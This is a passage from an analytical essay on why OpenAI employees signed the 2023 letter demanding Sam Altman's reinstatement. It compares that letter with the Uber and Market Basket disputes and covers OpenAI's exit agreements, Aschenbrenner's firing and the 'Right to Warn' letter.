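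For an employee who cared only about money and shared those doubts, the best outcome was for Altman to return to OpenAI and the share sale to be completed. The next best was a job at Microsoft at roughly the same pay, and the worst was staying at a shrinking OpenAI. The letter's signers demanded the first outcome and threatened to take the second, so such an employee had good reason to sign.

Sutskever is a difficult case for the financial explanation, because his vote to dismiss Altman is a reminder that a large stake does not dictate what its owner does. He told the court in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, when the company was valued at $850 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. If he owned about the same share in 2023, his stake was worth some $700 million at the tender price. He had far more to lose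 than almost any of the staff, yet he voted to dismiss Altman a few weeks before the sale was due to close. Perhaps he did not see the danger to his holding then, since he had not expected the staff to mind much, but he could not have missed it by Monday.

### Fear that OpenAI would fall apart

Campbell gave the clearest account of a different motive. She had joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on preparing for AI more capable than people. In May 2026 she testified for Musk. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, Business Insider's report of the hearing, she told the jury she had signed the letter only because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about AI safety. She had understood that "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate" was for him to return.

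Her testimony matters because she took OpenAI's mission seriously and gave it as her reason for opposing the board. She thought the directors' decision would hand the company's work to an owner with no such mission. Nadella made much the same point at the trial about what would happen if OpenAI imploded.

Campbell may have remembered her support for Altman as more reluctant than it was. Piedmont Exedra reports that she was speaking two and a half years later, after OpenAI had dissolved her team and she had left. By then she had a low opinion of the company's direction. The jury did not have to judge the point, because it found that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Still, her account is sworn, specific and under her own name, which makes it better evidence about one person than the anonymous interviews are.

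Murati and Sutskever, the two best-informed signatories, gave similar reasons for signing. Murati testified that Altman had spread distrust among executives, yet she wanted him to remain chief executive. She said OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", in testimony quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Fortune (2026) reports that Sutskever explained his signature to the court by saying of the company, "I simply cared for it, and I didn't want it to be destroyed".

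The wish to save the company is hard to separate from money. If OpenAI had fallen apart, everyone's units would have lost their value, so an employee worried about a $5.9 million grant and one worried about years of research would both have said they wanted to save the company. Campbell's reason is easier to distinguish from money because she described a fear about Microsoft that had nothing to do with her pay.

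The staff also partly created their own fear. On Friday afternoon OpenAI had lost its chief executive and its president but still had its models, Microsoft's servers and nearly all its researchers. It came close to collapse because the researchers might leave. Each person who signed to prevent a collapse made the threat to leave more serious, which gave the next person more reason to be afraid. Someone like Campbell could reasonably conclude on Monday that only Altman's return would keep OpenAI together, even if on Friday she would have preferred that everyone stay and let the board find a successor.

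### Loyalty to Altman and anger at the board

Some employees were clearly loyal to Altman. When Benioff offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, several publicly turned him down. India TV's *'Compensation never crossed my mind'* (2023) quotes a reply thanking him for a "super generous offer" and saying the team was "with @sama", Altman's username on X.

Those replies are less impressive than they look. The people who wrote them already expected either to get Altman back or to follow him to Microsoft, so they gave up very little by refusing Salesforce. They also knew that Altman and their colleagues could read the replies, which they wrote during a campaign to reinstate him.

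Sohail, however, gathers from the Business Insider interviews that staff did not have a cult-like attachment to Altman. According to DailyAI, employees were ready to leave OpenAI but meant to look for work at other AI startups. If that was common, staff would have gone to different companies rather than followed Altman, and the loyalty the letter seemed to express would not have lasted beyond their time at OpenAI.

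Anger at the directors is a more plausible motive. An employee did not have to like Altman to think that directors who had dismissed him without explanation should not be running the company. Anger also accounts for the demand that every director resign, which money does not fully explain. Anyone worried only about the valuation needed Altman back but had less reason to care whether the whole board resigned, except perhaps to reassure investors that he would not be dismissed again.

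The letter demanded both that the directors resign and that Altman return, and employees could not sign for only one. Employees who wanted the directors out but were undecided about Altman signed the same letter as those who strongly supported him and those who would have accepted the old board if it had reinstated him. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how large each group was.

### Why 97 percent signatures are not 97 percent conviction

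Some employees signed because others had, and both Sohail and Best of AI report that people interviewed by Business Insider had felt pressure to sign. Murati's name was first on the list, and other senior managers' names were near it. Refusing also seemed riskier than signing, because if the campaign succeeded, Altman would again run a company where almost everyone knew who had supported him, and if it failed, there might be no company left to punish the people who had signed. A few still refused, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team working on the control of future AI systems.

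In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled how people act when each person's choice depends on how many others have already acted. Each person has a threshold, the share of the group that must act before that person joins. Someone with a threshold of zero will sign a letter before anyone else has, while someone with a threshold of 50 percent waits until half the group has signed. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the group with a threshold of *x* or less. Once a share *x* has signed, a share *F*(*x*) is willing to, so the share of signers climbs from *x* to *F*(*x*), then to *F*(*F*(*x*)), and stops when *F*(*x*) = *x*.

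Imagine a company of 770 people in which 10 percent will sign regardless and 3 percent will never sign. The thresholds of the other 87 percent lie evenly between zero and 80 percent. Until the count passes 80 percent,

*F*(*x*) = 0.10 + 0.87 × (*x* / 0.80).

The 77 people who would sign alone go first. They are 10 percent of the staff, so people with thresholds up to 10 percent join, which brings the count to 21 percent. The next rounds bring it to 33, 46, 60, 75 and 91 percent, and it stops at 97 percent, or 747 people. A second company of the same size, where 97 percent of the staff would each have signed alone, would also end up with 747 names. An outsider who sees only the final list cannot tell the two companies apart.

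A small change to the first company stops the process. If 10 percent still sign regardless, but the thresholds of the 87 percent start at 15 percent instead of zero, the letter fails with 77 names because nobody else has a threshold low enough to follow. The staff then need some other reason to expect a large turnout. The tipping point works out to about 30 percent, or about 230 people. If staff expect more colleagues than that to sign, the count rises to 97 percent, and if they expect fewer, it falls back to 10 percent.

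OpenAI's staff had reason to expect their colleagues to sign. Hundreds of them had posted the same sentence in support of Altman over the weekend, at almost no risk, and the senior managers who organised the letter could show a list that already included important names. Either the posts or the list might have persuaded enough people to sign that the rest followed, without changing anyone's opinion of Altman.

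Employees can have thresholds even without social pressure. Those who care only about money have one because unvested units lose their value as more colleagues prepare to leave. Those who fear for the company have one because Altman's return looks more necessary with every name on the list. Someone with a high threshold may still badly want Altman back, but wait for 300 signatures because a visa or a mortgage makes it dangerous to go first. The model therefore shows that the number of staff who supported the letter cannot be inferred from the number who signed it, but it does not show that only a minority supported it.

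The names of the first hundred signers would be the best evidence of conviction, but the newspapers' running counts start at nearly 500 signatures.

### Whether equity ties staff to the chief executive

Asplund comes close to arguing that paying staff in equity makes them loyal to the chief executive. Asplund estimates that OpenAI's technical staff earned at least $925,000 a year, only about a third of it in cash, and writes that the growth of the rest was "directly linked to CEO Sam Altman's fundraising prowess".

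Employees who own shares have a financial reason to oppose a chief executive's dismissal if investors would value the company less without that person. The engineer with the $5.9 million grant would lose about $3 million if OpenAI's value fell from $86 billion to $43 billion. But if investors thought a new chief executive would make the company worth $100 billion, the same engineer would gain about $1 million. Investors often welcome the removal of a chief executive they consider a failure, and staff who own shares then have a financial reason to welcome it too.

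Equity therefore gives staff a reason to side with a chief executive only while share buyers believe that the company's value depends on that person. Buyers believed this in November 2023. Altman had raised most of OpenAI's money, and the South China Morning Post reported that Nadella told Bloomberg on Monday, "Irrespective of where Sam is, he's working with Microsoft". A buyer who heard that could expect OpenAI's most important partner to back Altman's new team.

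However, part of the expected fall in value came from the risk that staff would leave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that investors would have valued OpenAI at $70 billion without Altman if everyone else stayed, and at $10 billion if most of the researchers left. If there were no risk of the researchers leaving, the dismissal would cost shareholders 19 percent of the $86 billion valuation. With a 90 percent chance of them leaving, the expected value would drop to $16 billion, a loss of 81 percent. Investors did mark OpenAI down because the staff might leave, and the lower valuation gave the staff more reason to go.

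A board therefore has more room to act than in the simple version of the argument. If the directors had won over Murati and the leading researchers before they acted, investors would have had less to fear and the staff less to lose. Removing a man whom investors trusted would still have caused some loss, but it might have been closer to the first of those losses than to the second.

Waiting until the sale had closed would probably have helped the directors less than it seems. Employees with units to sell would have had their money, and would not have blamed the directors for taking it away in the last two weeks. But about 99 percent of the company's value, including every unvested unit, would still have been on paper and exposed to the same fall. People with several million dollars in the bank also find it easier to resign. The directors also had a reason not to wait, because they thought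 Altman would stop them if he found out.

Altman's own finances are another reason to distinguish loyalty to the company's value from loyalty to him. He told a Senate hearing in 2023, "I have no equity in OpenAI." *Memes on his phone! Sam Altmans trial testimony takes a turn* (2026) reports that he admitted at the trial to an indirect stake through Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. Musk's lawyers suggested that Altman may have misled the Senate, according to Tech Brew. But he reportedly held no direct stake in 2023, which is very unusual for someone who co-founded and runs a company of that size.

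The employees' fortunes therefore depended on Altman's work much more directly than his own did, because his wealth came from elsewhere. Asplund notes that Altman had put $375 million into Helion, a nuclear fusion company, which agreed to sell electricity to Microsoft three months after Microsoft announced its $10 billion investment in OpenAI. OpenAI's staff owned no part of Helion through their units. If Altman had favoured one of his other companies at OpenAI's expense, their equity would have given staff a reason to side with a board that stopped him.

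### Evidence that would separate the motives

The available evidence suggests that more employees signed because they wanted the company to survive, for financial and other reasons, than because they were devoted to Altman. Three people with serious doubts about him said they signed because OpenAI might collapse, and an employee who thought he was a mediocre chief executive talked about equity. Pressure probably accounts for many of the late signatures. It is still unclear how much of the employees' concern for OpenAI was concern for their equity in it.

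OpenAI's records could help show why staff signed. The company knows how much equity each employee held in November 2023, how much of it had vested and at what price it was granted. If someone also kept the order of the signatures, a researcher could check whether the people with the most to lose signed first. Recent recruits would be an especially useful comparison, because anyone hired that autumn at a valuation near $86 billion had made almost no gain on paper. If they signed as early as colleagues whose equity had quadrupled in value, the financial explanation would look much weaker. If signatures came in by team, shortly after each team's manager had signed, pressure would look like a more likely explanation.

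Private messages between ordinary employees would also help. An anonymous vote that weekend would have been even better, with separate questions on whether Altman should return, whether the directors should resign and whether the voter would really leave.

The other signatories' reasons could have become clear only if events had gone differently. If Thrive had promised on Saturday to buy shares at the $86 billion valuation whoever ran OpenAI, that would have greatly weakened the financial motive for signing but not the motive of loyalty to Altman. If Microsoft had said it would hire nobody, Campbell's stated reason would have disappeared, but the engineer with the $5.9 million grant would still have wanted the valuation back. Neither happened, so the closest available test is a workforce that demanded its chief executive back but had no shares of its own to protect.

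## Uber and Market Basket, where staff also demanded their chief executive back

Staff at Market Basket, a family-owned supermarket chain in New England, owned no shares in the company. In 2014 they stopped work until their dismissed chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, returned. The board removed him again in 2025, and he did not return. Uber's staff did own shares, but when they asked for their former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, to return in 2017, he was not reinstated.

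### The Market Basket walkout of 2014

Much of what is known about both Market Basket disputes comes from *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (2026), Laster's Delaware ruling on the second. Demoulas had run the chain since 2008, while two branches of his family shared ownership. In June 2014 a relative who usually voted with him switched sides and gave his cousins a majority of the shares. They replaced two directors, and the new board majority dismissed him for withholding information and refusing to meet with its members.

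The walkout that followed lasted weeks. Customers boycotted the stores, and many suppliers refused to fill orders. Bill Shea, a longtime director, testified that most employees "were on the street" and that "all the stores eventually closed". The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and nearly went bankrupt. In July Demoulas proposed that he and his three sisters buy out the cousins, and in August the two sides agreed on a price of $1.6 billion, all of it borrowed. He returned as chief executive, and the purchase closed in December. Staff went back to work and the company reinstated the managers it had laid off, according to OnLabor, a blog on labour law.

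Employees can evidently get a board's decision reversed without owning any shares. Market Basket's employees may have had motives besides loyalty. The company shared its profits with staff through a company plan, and Valley News (2026) notes Demoulas's reputation for paying decent wages. Employees who expected the cousins to run the chain for quicker returns had pay and benefits to protect.

Market Basket's staff didn't need jobs elsewhere, because they meant to come back. A supermarket loses sales on the first day its staff stay away, and its customers can shop at other stores. A few days without research would have hurt OpenAI much less, so its staff had to threaten to leave for good, and for that they needed other jobs to go to.

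Laster found that Demoulas had led the walkout. Demoulas denied it, and Laster compared the denial to Henry II's claim that he never ordered the killing of Thomas Becket. Demoulas's top lieutenant testified that Demoulas had asked more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if the cousins dismissed him. As at OpenAI, the dismissed chief executive was involved in the campaign to bring him back, but he could not have made the customers join in.

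### The Uber petition of 2017

Uber was still a private company in June 2017, so staff who held its shares generally had no easy way to sell them. Investors valued it at nearly $70 billion (King, 2017, *Everyone Who Has Left Uber in the Last Few Months*). Kalanick, its co-founder, resigned as chief executive on 21 June after five shareholders demanded that he go (Jenkins, 2017, *‘Nobody Cares About Uber More’*).

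By the next day employees were signing a petition to reinstate Kalanick (Marinova, 2017, *Uber Staffers Are Signing a Petition to Reinstate Ex-CEO Travis Kalanick*). Axios' *More than 1,000 Uber employees ask for Travis Kalanick to return* includes the full text. More than 1,100 full-time employees signed in under twelve hours, using their Uber logins to open a shared document. They called Kalanick "flawed, as we all are" but "critical to our future success", and asked the board to give him "an operational role". The board did not, and in August Uber hired Dara Khosrowshahi from the travel company Expedia.

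The signatories made up nearly 10 percent of Uber's staff, not counting drivers. Most employees had not yet seen the petition, so more might have signed with time. But the signatories did not threaten to resign or stop work if the board refused. Kalanick had no new company for them to join, and no other employer seems to have offered to hire them as a group.

The people who wanted Kalanick gone also owned part of Uber. Its directors answered to shareholders, and a director who gave in to the petition would have had to defy several large ones. Not all investors agreed. Mood Rowghani, a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, told Axios that founders were "a precious asset". But the board had made clear that it thought Kalanick was doing the company more harm than good, according to BGR's *Over 1,000 Uber Employees Want Travis Kalanick Back*.

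Equity did not give Uber's staff an obvious reason to sign either. After months of scandal, employees who blamed Kalanick could expect the shares to gain from his departure. Kalanick did not lead the campaign himself, whereas Altman and Demoulas both fought to return. He kept his seat on the board but said he had stepped aside so that Uber would not be "distracted with another fight".

Uber's staff therefore lacked nearly everything that OpenAI's staff had, so it is hard to tell which missing condition mattered most. The second dispute at Market Basket allows a closer comparison, because the company and the chief executive were the same as in 2014.

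### Market Basket in 2025

After the buyout, Demoulas owned 28.4 percent of the company, each of his three sisters owned 20.4 percent, and a trust for their children held the rest, so the sisters could outvote him when they agreed. According to *There’s Only One Boss* (2026), the law firm Goodwin's summary of the case, they used their votes from 2019 to elect three outside directors, who had a majority on the board by late 2023.

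In August 2024 those directors gave Demoulas five written requests. They asked for budgets, a say over building projects above $10 million, presentations from other managers, and his help finding a successor other than his children. They also asked that the company not celebrate the 2014 walkout. Five days later, a large publicity campaign celebrating the walkout began.

In April 2025 the directors heard that Demoulas's lieutenants were pressing store managers to "choose sides" if anything happened to him. He also had the company pay its 30,000 employees $15 million in bonuses, about $500 each, to thank them for 2014, without telling the board. The directors saw the bonuses as an attempt to win staff over before a fight.

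The evidence that staff would walk out was weak. The board's chair, Jay Hachigian, admitted that he had not tried to verify the reports, and a recently retired executive had told two directors in January that he doubted there would be a walkout. But the directors remembered how close the company had come to bankruptcy. They hired lawyers and three public relations firms, and formed a committee that excluded Demoulas's remaining ally on the board. Hachigian had already asked a possible interim chief executive whether he would serve.

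On 28 May, Market Basket's board suspended Demoulas with pay, along with his lieutenants, his children and his brother-in-law. The board told the press the same day that it had "credible allegations" of a planned walkout. CBS News reported that Demoulas's spokesperson called the board's investigation "a farcical cover for a hostile takeover".

Demoulas's supporters set up a website that published the directors' and sisters' contact details, and some of them received death threats. On 1 August an opinion piece in the Boston Globe called for a customer boycott, and the campaign promoted it. Two suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company sites to urge employees to support Demoulas, until the company obtained an injunction. Yet Laster's account of those months mentions no mass walkout or store closures. Other executives kept the business running, and on 9 September the directors dismissed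 Demoulas.

The board's investigators concluded that he had "condoned, and more likely orchestrated" a plan for a walkout if he lost his job. This finding calls for some caution because the investigators worked for the law firm already advising the directors, though employees had confirmed that the lieutenants encouraged a stoppage. That encouragement is weak evidence that tens of thousands of people would have joined.

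Laster upheld the dismissal on 20 April 2026. He found that the directors had acted in good faith and could reasonably treat Demoulas's resistance to oversight as a threat to the company, even though he ran the stores well. The company was performing well under its finance chief as interim chief executive. Grocery Dive reported after the ruling that Market Basket was not for sale and that Demoulas remained a shareholder. The chain has kept expanding and is due to open a store in Scarborough, Maine, on 6 November 2026, according to WCYY's *Market Basket Sets Grand Opening Date For Scarborough, Maine, Store* (2026). In 2024 the directors had learned of a land purchase in that town minutes before the public did.

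The events of 2014 may not have been repeated for several reasons. The directors suspended the most likely organisers at the start, explained their actions the same day and did not bring in an outsider to run the stores. The sisters, who backed the removal according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Grocery Chain CEO Loses Fight With Sisters Over Ouster* (2026), did not want to sell, so a walkout would have had to last until they changed their minds. Or the retired executive may have been right that the staff were never going to walk out. One case cannot show which of these explanations is right, but it shows that a popular chief executive who has won such a fight before can still lose the next one.

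### Why managers and workers may be natural allies

A chief executive and staff can share interests without feeling loyal to each other. *Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control* (Pagano and Volpin, 2005) presents a mathematical model in which shared interests ally managers and workers against a raider, someone who tries to buy control of a company against its managers' wishes.

The model begins with how much a company must pay to make people work hard. Suppose effort costs a worker *e*, and the manager checks a fraction *q* of the staff. A worker caught shirking falls back to *w*₀, the wage available elsewhere. Someone who works hard ends up with *w* − *e*, while someone who shirks can expect *qw*₀ + (1 − *q*)*w*. Hard work is the better choice only if the wage is at least

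*w* = *w*₀ + *e* / *q*.

The more closely a manager supervises, the less the company has to pay. Suppose a company has 1,000 workers who each value avoiding effort at $10,000. If the manager checks a quarter of them, every worker must earn $40,000 more than they could earn elsewhere. If the manager checks half, $20,000 more is enough, and the company saves $20 million.

But managers dislike supervising staff closely, and Pagano and Volpin call the benefit of avoiding it a "quiet life". Suppose close supervision would save the company $20 million, and a quiet life is worth $2 million to a manager who owns 5 percent of the company. The manager will leave the staff alone, because the manager's share of the saving would be only $1 million. A raider who had bought half the company would receive $10 million and would supervise strictly. The workers therefore prefer the manager they have. They can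 also trust the manager to keep paying well, since other shareholders bear most of the cost.

A raider gains from a takeover only through the shares it held before bidding, because other shareholders will not sell for less than their shares will be worth afterwards. If the takeover saves $20 million, a raider who already held 10 percent gains $2 million, enough to justify a bid that costs $1.5 million in fees. The manager can stop the bid by giving a quarter of the workers long-term contracts that a new owner cannot renegotiate. This reduces the raider's gain to $1.5 million, which only covers the fees.

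Employee shareholdings are a stronger defence if the raider needs those shares to gain control. Suppose the staff own 15 percent. A takeover would cost them $20 million in wages and return $3 million to them as shareholders, so they would want another $17 million before they sold. The raider stands to make only $2 million, so it gives up. Pagano and Volpin predict that managers will set up staff share plans as a defence when they own little of the company themselves and face a serious takeover threat.

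Managers have used staff share plans to resist takeovers. Under a Delaware law of 1987, a bidder who bought more than 15 percent of a company generally had to wait three years to complete a takeover, unless it acquired 85 percent of the shares or won special approval. Friendly shareholders with 15 percent could therefore delay a bid. Polaroid was the first to use a staff share plan for this purpose, against a bid from Shamrock Holdings, and many companies copied it. When the French group LVMH tried to take over Gucci in 1999, Gucci's managers set up a staff plan, workers put their severance fund into the company's shares, and the bid failed.

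Pagano and Volpin also cite statistical studies that found that companies with staff share plans received fewer takeover bids, and that share prices fell when companies announced such plans. One of these studies, by Joshua Rauh, found that employee ownership fell after Delaware's courts approved the "poison pill", a device that lets a board dilute a hostile bidder's stake. This is good evidence that managers used the plans to defend against takeovers, because managers who wanted them only for tax or morale reasons had no reason to cut back when they gained another defence.

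*Employee-Manager Alliances and Shareholder Returns from Acquisitions* finds that this protection leaves managers freer to buy other companies at a loss to their own shareholders when employees hold many votes. Employees support the managers only as long as the managers treat them well.

Market Basket only partly fits the theory. Its staff had good pay to defend, but Demoulas owned more than a quarter of the company after 2014, and in the model a manager with such a large stake has much less reason to be generous at other owners' expense. Generous pay may simply have been good for business. Laster describes a strategy of looking after employees so that they look after customers, and found that even the walkout eventually helped the company by strengthening brand loyalty.

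Altman is closer to the manager in the model, since he reportedly held no direct stake in OpenAI in 2023. He had little to lose personally from generous equity grants to staff that diluted the investors. But rivals were bidding for the same researchers, so a chief executive with a large stake might have paid staff just as much.

### What carries over to a mission board

The 2014 walkout at Market Basket made Arthur T. Demoulas's cousins willing to sell control of the company for $1.6 billion, though it did not persuade them that they had been wrong about him. The OpenAI dispute could not have ended the same way. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shares to buy and its directors could not take money for leaving, so staff had to make the directors themselves change course.

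OpenAI's staff also lacked the voting power of Polaroid's employees, who could block a bidder that needed their shares. OpenAI's PPUs gave staff no votes that the board needed.

The more relevant part of Pagano and Volpin's model is an extension in which workers without shares can raise the cost of a takeover by protesting and lobbying politicians. When the German steelmaker Krupp-Hoesch announced a hostile bid for its rival Thyssen in 1997, unions, politicians and the press joined in opposing it, and Krupp withdrew the bid and later negotiated a friendly deal. OpenAI's staff similarly made it harder for the board to keep Altman out.

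A raider gives up when the expected costs exceed the profit, but OpenAI's directors stood to make no profit. They were weighing harm to the mission, so a financial loss that would have stopped a raider might not have stopped them.

A mission board also has no owners to support it. Market Basket's directors in 2025 had the support of sisters who owned 61 percent of the company, and Uber's had large shareholders who wanted a new chief executive. Either board could expect its owners to bear some losses while it waited for the staff to calm down. OpenAI's directors had only their legal authority, and the company's investors sided with the staff.

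OpenAI's board could have made some of the same preparations as Market Basket's directors, such as giving the chief executive written demands and having an explanation ready for the press. Suspending the chief executive's closest allies would have been much riskier. A supermarket can run for a summer under its other executives, but at OpenAI the allies included the people who led the research, and suspending them might have set off the mass resignation the board needed to prevent.

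## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to cancel equity

OpenAI's directors had leverage against a walkout that Market Basket's directors lacked. The company's contracts allowed it to cancel the equity of people who left, including vested units, and to decide which former employees could sell theirs. The directors do not seem to have used these powers in November 2023. The public learned of them in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper reported on them for Vox.

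### What departing staff had to sign

New OpenAI recruits agreed to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their vested units. A general release is usually a promise not to sue over past disputes, such as unpaid wages, and few recruits thought much about this requirement when they joined.

When employees left, they learned that the release also included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, and that they had to keep the agreement itself secret. In return, OpenAI offered only the equity they had already earned. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, according to a passage from Piper's first report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

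In two cases Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, although the original contract allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another representative told a second employee that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity".

A court would probably not have enforced the ban on criticism. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and these employees already had a right to their units if they signed an ordinary release. OpenAI arguably gave them nothing in return for also promising not to criticize it. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, later wrote that she thought, based on legal advice, that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. But an employee with a week to decide and millions of dollars at stake had good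 reason not to test that in court.

### Why control over share sales was enough

After one former employee hired a lawyer and declined to sign, OpenAI stopped warning him that it could cancel his units and told him instead that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events".

Excluding someone from tender offers was probably a stronger threat than canceling their vested units. OpenAI's documents gave it complete discretion over who could take part, so it only had to leave the person off the list. Canceling vested units would have meant taking away something an employee had earned, and OpenAI might have had to defend that in court.

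The threat had force because former staff then had no other way to turn their units into cash. The engineer who joined in November 2021, for example, had $4.3 million of vested units two years later. If OpenAI excluded the engineer from every tender offer, and the engineer saw a one-in-five chance of someday cashing in at that value through a public listing or some other route, the units would be worth about $860,000 to the engineer, and less if the wait was long. OpenAI would have removed 80 percent of their value without cancelling any of them, and would have lost nothing, since the buyers could buy from someone else.

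CNBC (2024) reported that OpenAI also claimed the right to buy back former employees' units at any time at "fair market value". Former staff worried about how the company would set that value. They had reported a fair market value of zero to the tax authorities when they received each grant, and some asked whether OpenAI could take their units for nothing. The company replied that it had never forced anyone to sell at that price.

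These threats gave OpenAI far more power over a single critic than over a workforce threatening to leave together. If 700 people had gone to Microsoft in November 2023, the directors could have barred all of them from future tender offers, but there might have been no more tender offers and nothing worth selling. The safety researchers who resigned individually in the spring of 2024 still had a valuable stake to lose because OpenAI was thriving.

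### Kokotajlo's refusal and the reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance team in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly as it tried to build artificial general intelligence. He and his wife decided that his freedom to criticise OpenAI mattered more than his vested units, which were worth about $2 million. He told the company that he could not sign the exit agreement because he thought the policy was unethical. By his account, OpenAI accepted his decision.

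People who had signed could not mention the agreement, so Kokotajlo's refusal to sign did much to expose it. Vox published its first report on Friday 17 May. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned the same week. Altman apologised the day after the report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision but should have.

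Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at the weekly staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exceptions were those whose agreements were mutual, meaning OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Piper said Sutskever's agreement was mutual.

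OpenAI had a commercial reason to back down quickly. It paid its researchers largely in equity, and every employee would eventually leave. If employees doubted that they could keep their vested units, OpenAI would have to offer more units or more cash to compete with companies whose equity came without such conditions.

The release left some former employees' obligations unclear. William Saunders, a former researcher, reported that some emails said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. Jeremy Schlatter, who had left years earlier, was free to criticise the company but thought he still could not reveal that he had promised not to, and he had to ask permission to mention it.

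The May emails also left OpenAI in control of share sales. In June it gave up most of that leverage too, by treating former staff the same as current staff and promising not to force anyone to sell at fair market value. Fortune reports that the looser rules applied to the sale to SoftBank that December.

But CNBC noted an exception. When holders offer more units than investors have agreed to buy, current staff get priority. For example, if investors bring $800 million and current staff want to sell $900 million, former staff might not be able to sell anything. OpenAI also did not clarify whether former employees could join its "donation rounds", in which current staff had been able to give vested equity to charity and receive a tax benefit.

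### Who had approved the terms

Kwon told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Documents Vox published on 22 May made it harder to believe that the executives had not known about it. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, had signed a separation letter that gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release "in order to retain such Units". Lightcap had signed the agreement that imposed secrecy and banned criticism.

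On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the holding company for employees' equity, and all three signatures on the signature page were his. The documents included the 60-day rule and allowed the company to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero.

Chief executives sign long legal documents without reading every clause, so these signatures do not prove that Altman knew. Kwon's signature is harder to explain, because the threat was written in plain language in the letter to the departing employee. OpenAI representatives were still pressing people to sign within a week that spring, so the clause had not simply been forgotten. When the first threat failed, someone decided to threaten exclusion from tender offers. If senior executives did not know, they had left subordinates free to threaten former colleagues with the loss of millions of dollars.

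### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the few employees who refused to sign the November letter, later turned down equity. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. Most of the public detail comes from an interview he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said he agreed that the old directors should resign but disliked parts of the letter, particularly that it did not ask for the new board to be independent. The letter did ask for two "lead independent directors", so presumably he wanted a stronger guarantee. He also recalled pressure to sign.

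By his account, his dismissal had more to do with a memo about security. He had warned that OpenAI was doing too little to protect its models and research secrets from foreign spies, especially China's. After a major security incident he shared the memo with the board, and human resources gave him an official warning for it. Before firing him, the company asked about his views on safety, his team's loyalty and what he had done during the fight over Altman.

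OpenAI said it fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the company was referring to a brainstorming document that he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing anything confidential. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, which he said matched his team's public mission. The company also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation. But he said it told him that it was firing him, rather than just warning him, because of the security memo.

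Both explanations may be partly true, since a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against someone who has annoyed it. OpenAI again cited mishandling of sensitive information when it fired three employees who say it punished them for speaking out about safety, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026). The evidence that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner for refusing to sign the November letter is weak. The questions about that month suggest that the company still cared who had taken which side, but he did not name his refusal as the reason.

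Aschenbrenner was just short of the one-year cliff, when units worth nearly $1 million would have begun to vest. OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed the exit documents, and he refused. This was closer to an ordinary severance deal than what Kokotajlo faced, because Aschenbrenner did not yet own the equity.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

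All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of an AI company who signed by name, and he said he had no particular complaint about his employer. Unlike the people who signed the new letter, the staff who signed the November letter had senior managers on their side and could expect Altman's gratitude if they won.

The signatories argued that AI companies know much more than outsiders about the dangers of their systems and have little duty to share it. Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. (Later laws have narrowed this gap.) They asked the companies for four commitments:

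- Do not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, and do not punish critics through their vested equity.
- Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation.
- Support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
- Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

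The demand about confidential information was the contentious one. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought it would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary, and predicted that product teams would then stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that her colleagues included her in discussions of product launches, even though she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

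Achiam exaggerated how much the signatories were asking for, since they accepted that staff should use an adequate anonymous channel first. But they did not say who would decide that the channel had failed. If employees decide, a company has to trust the judgement of everyone with access to its secrets, but staff have very little protection if the company decides. An outside body could decide, but only if companies let staff show it confidential material.

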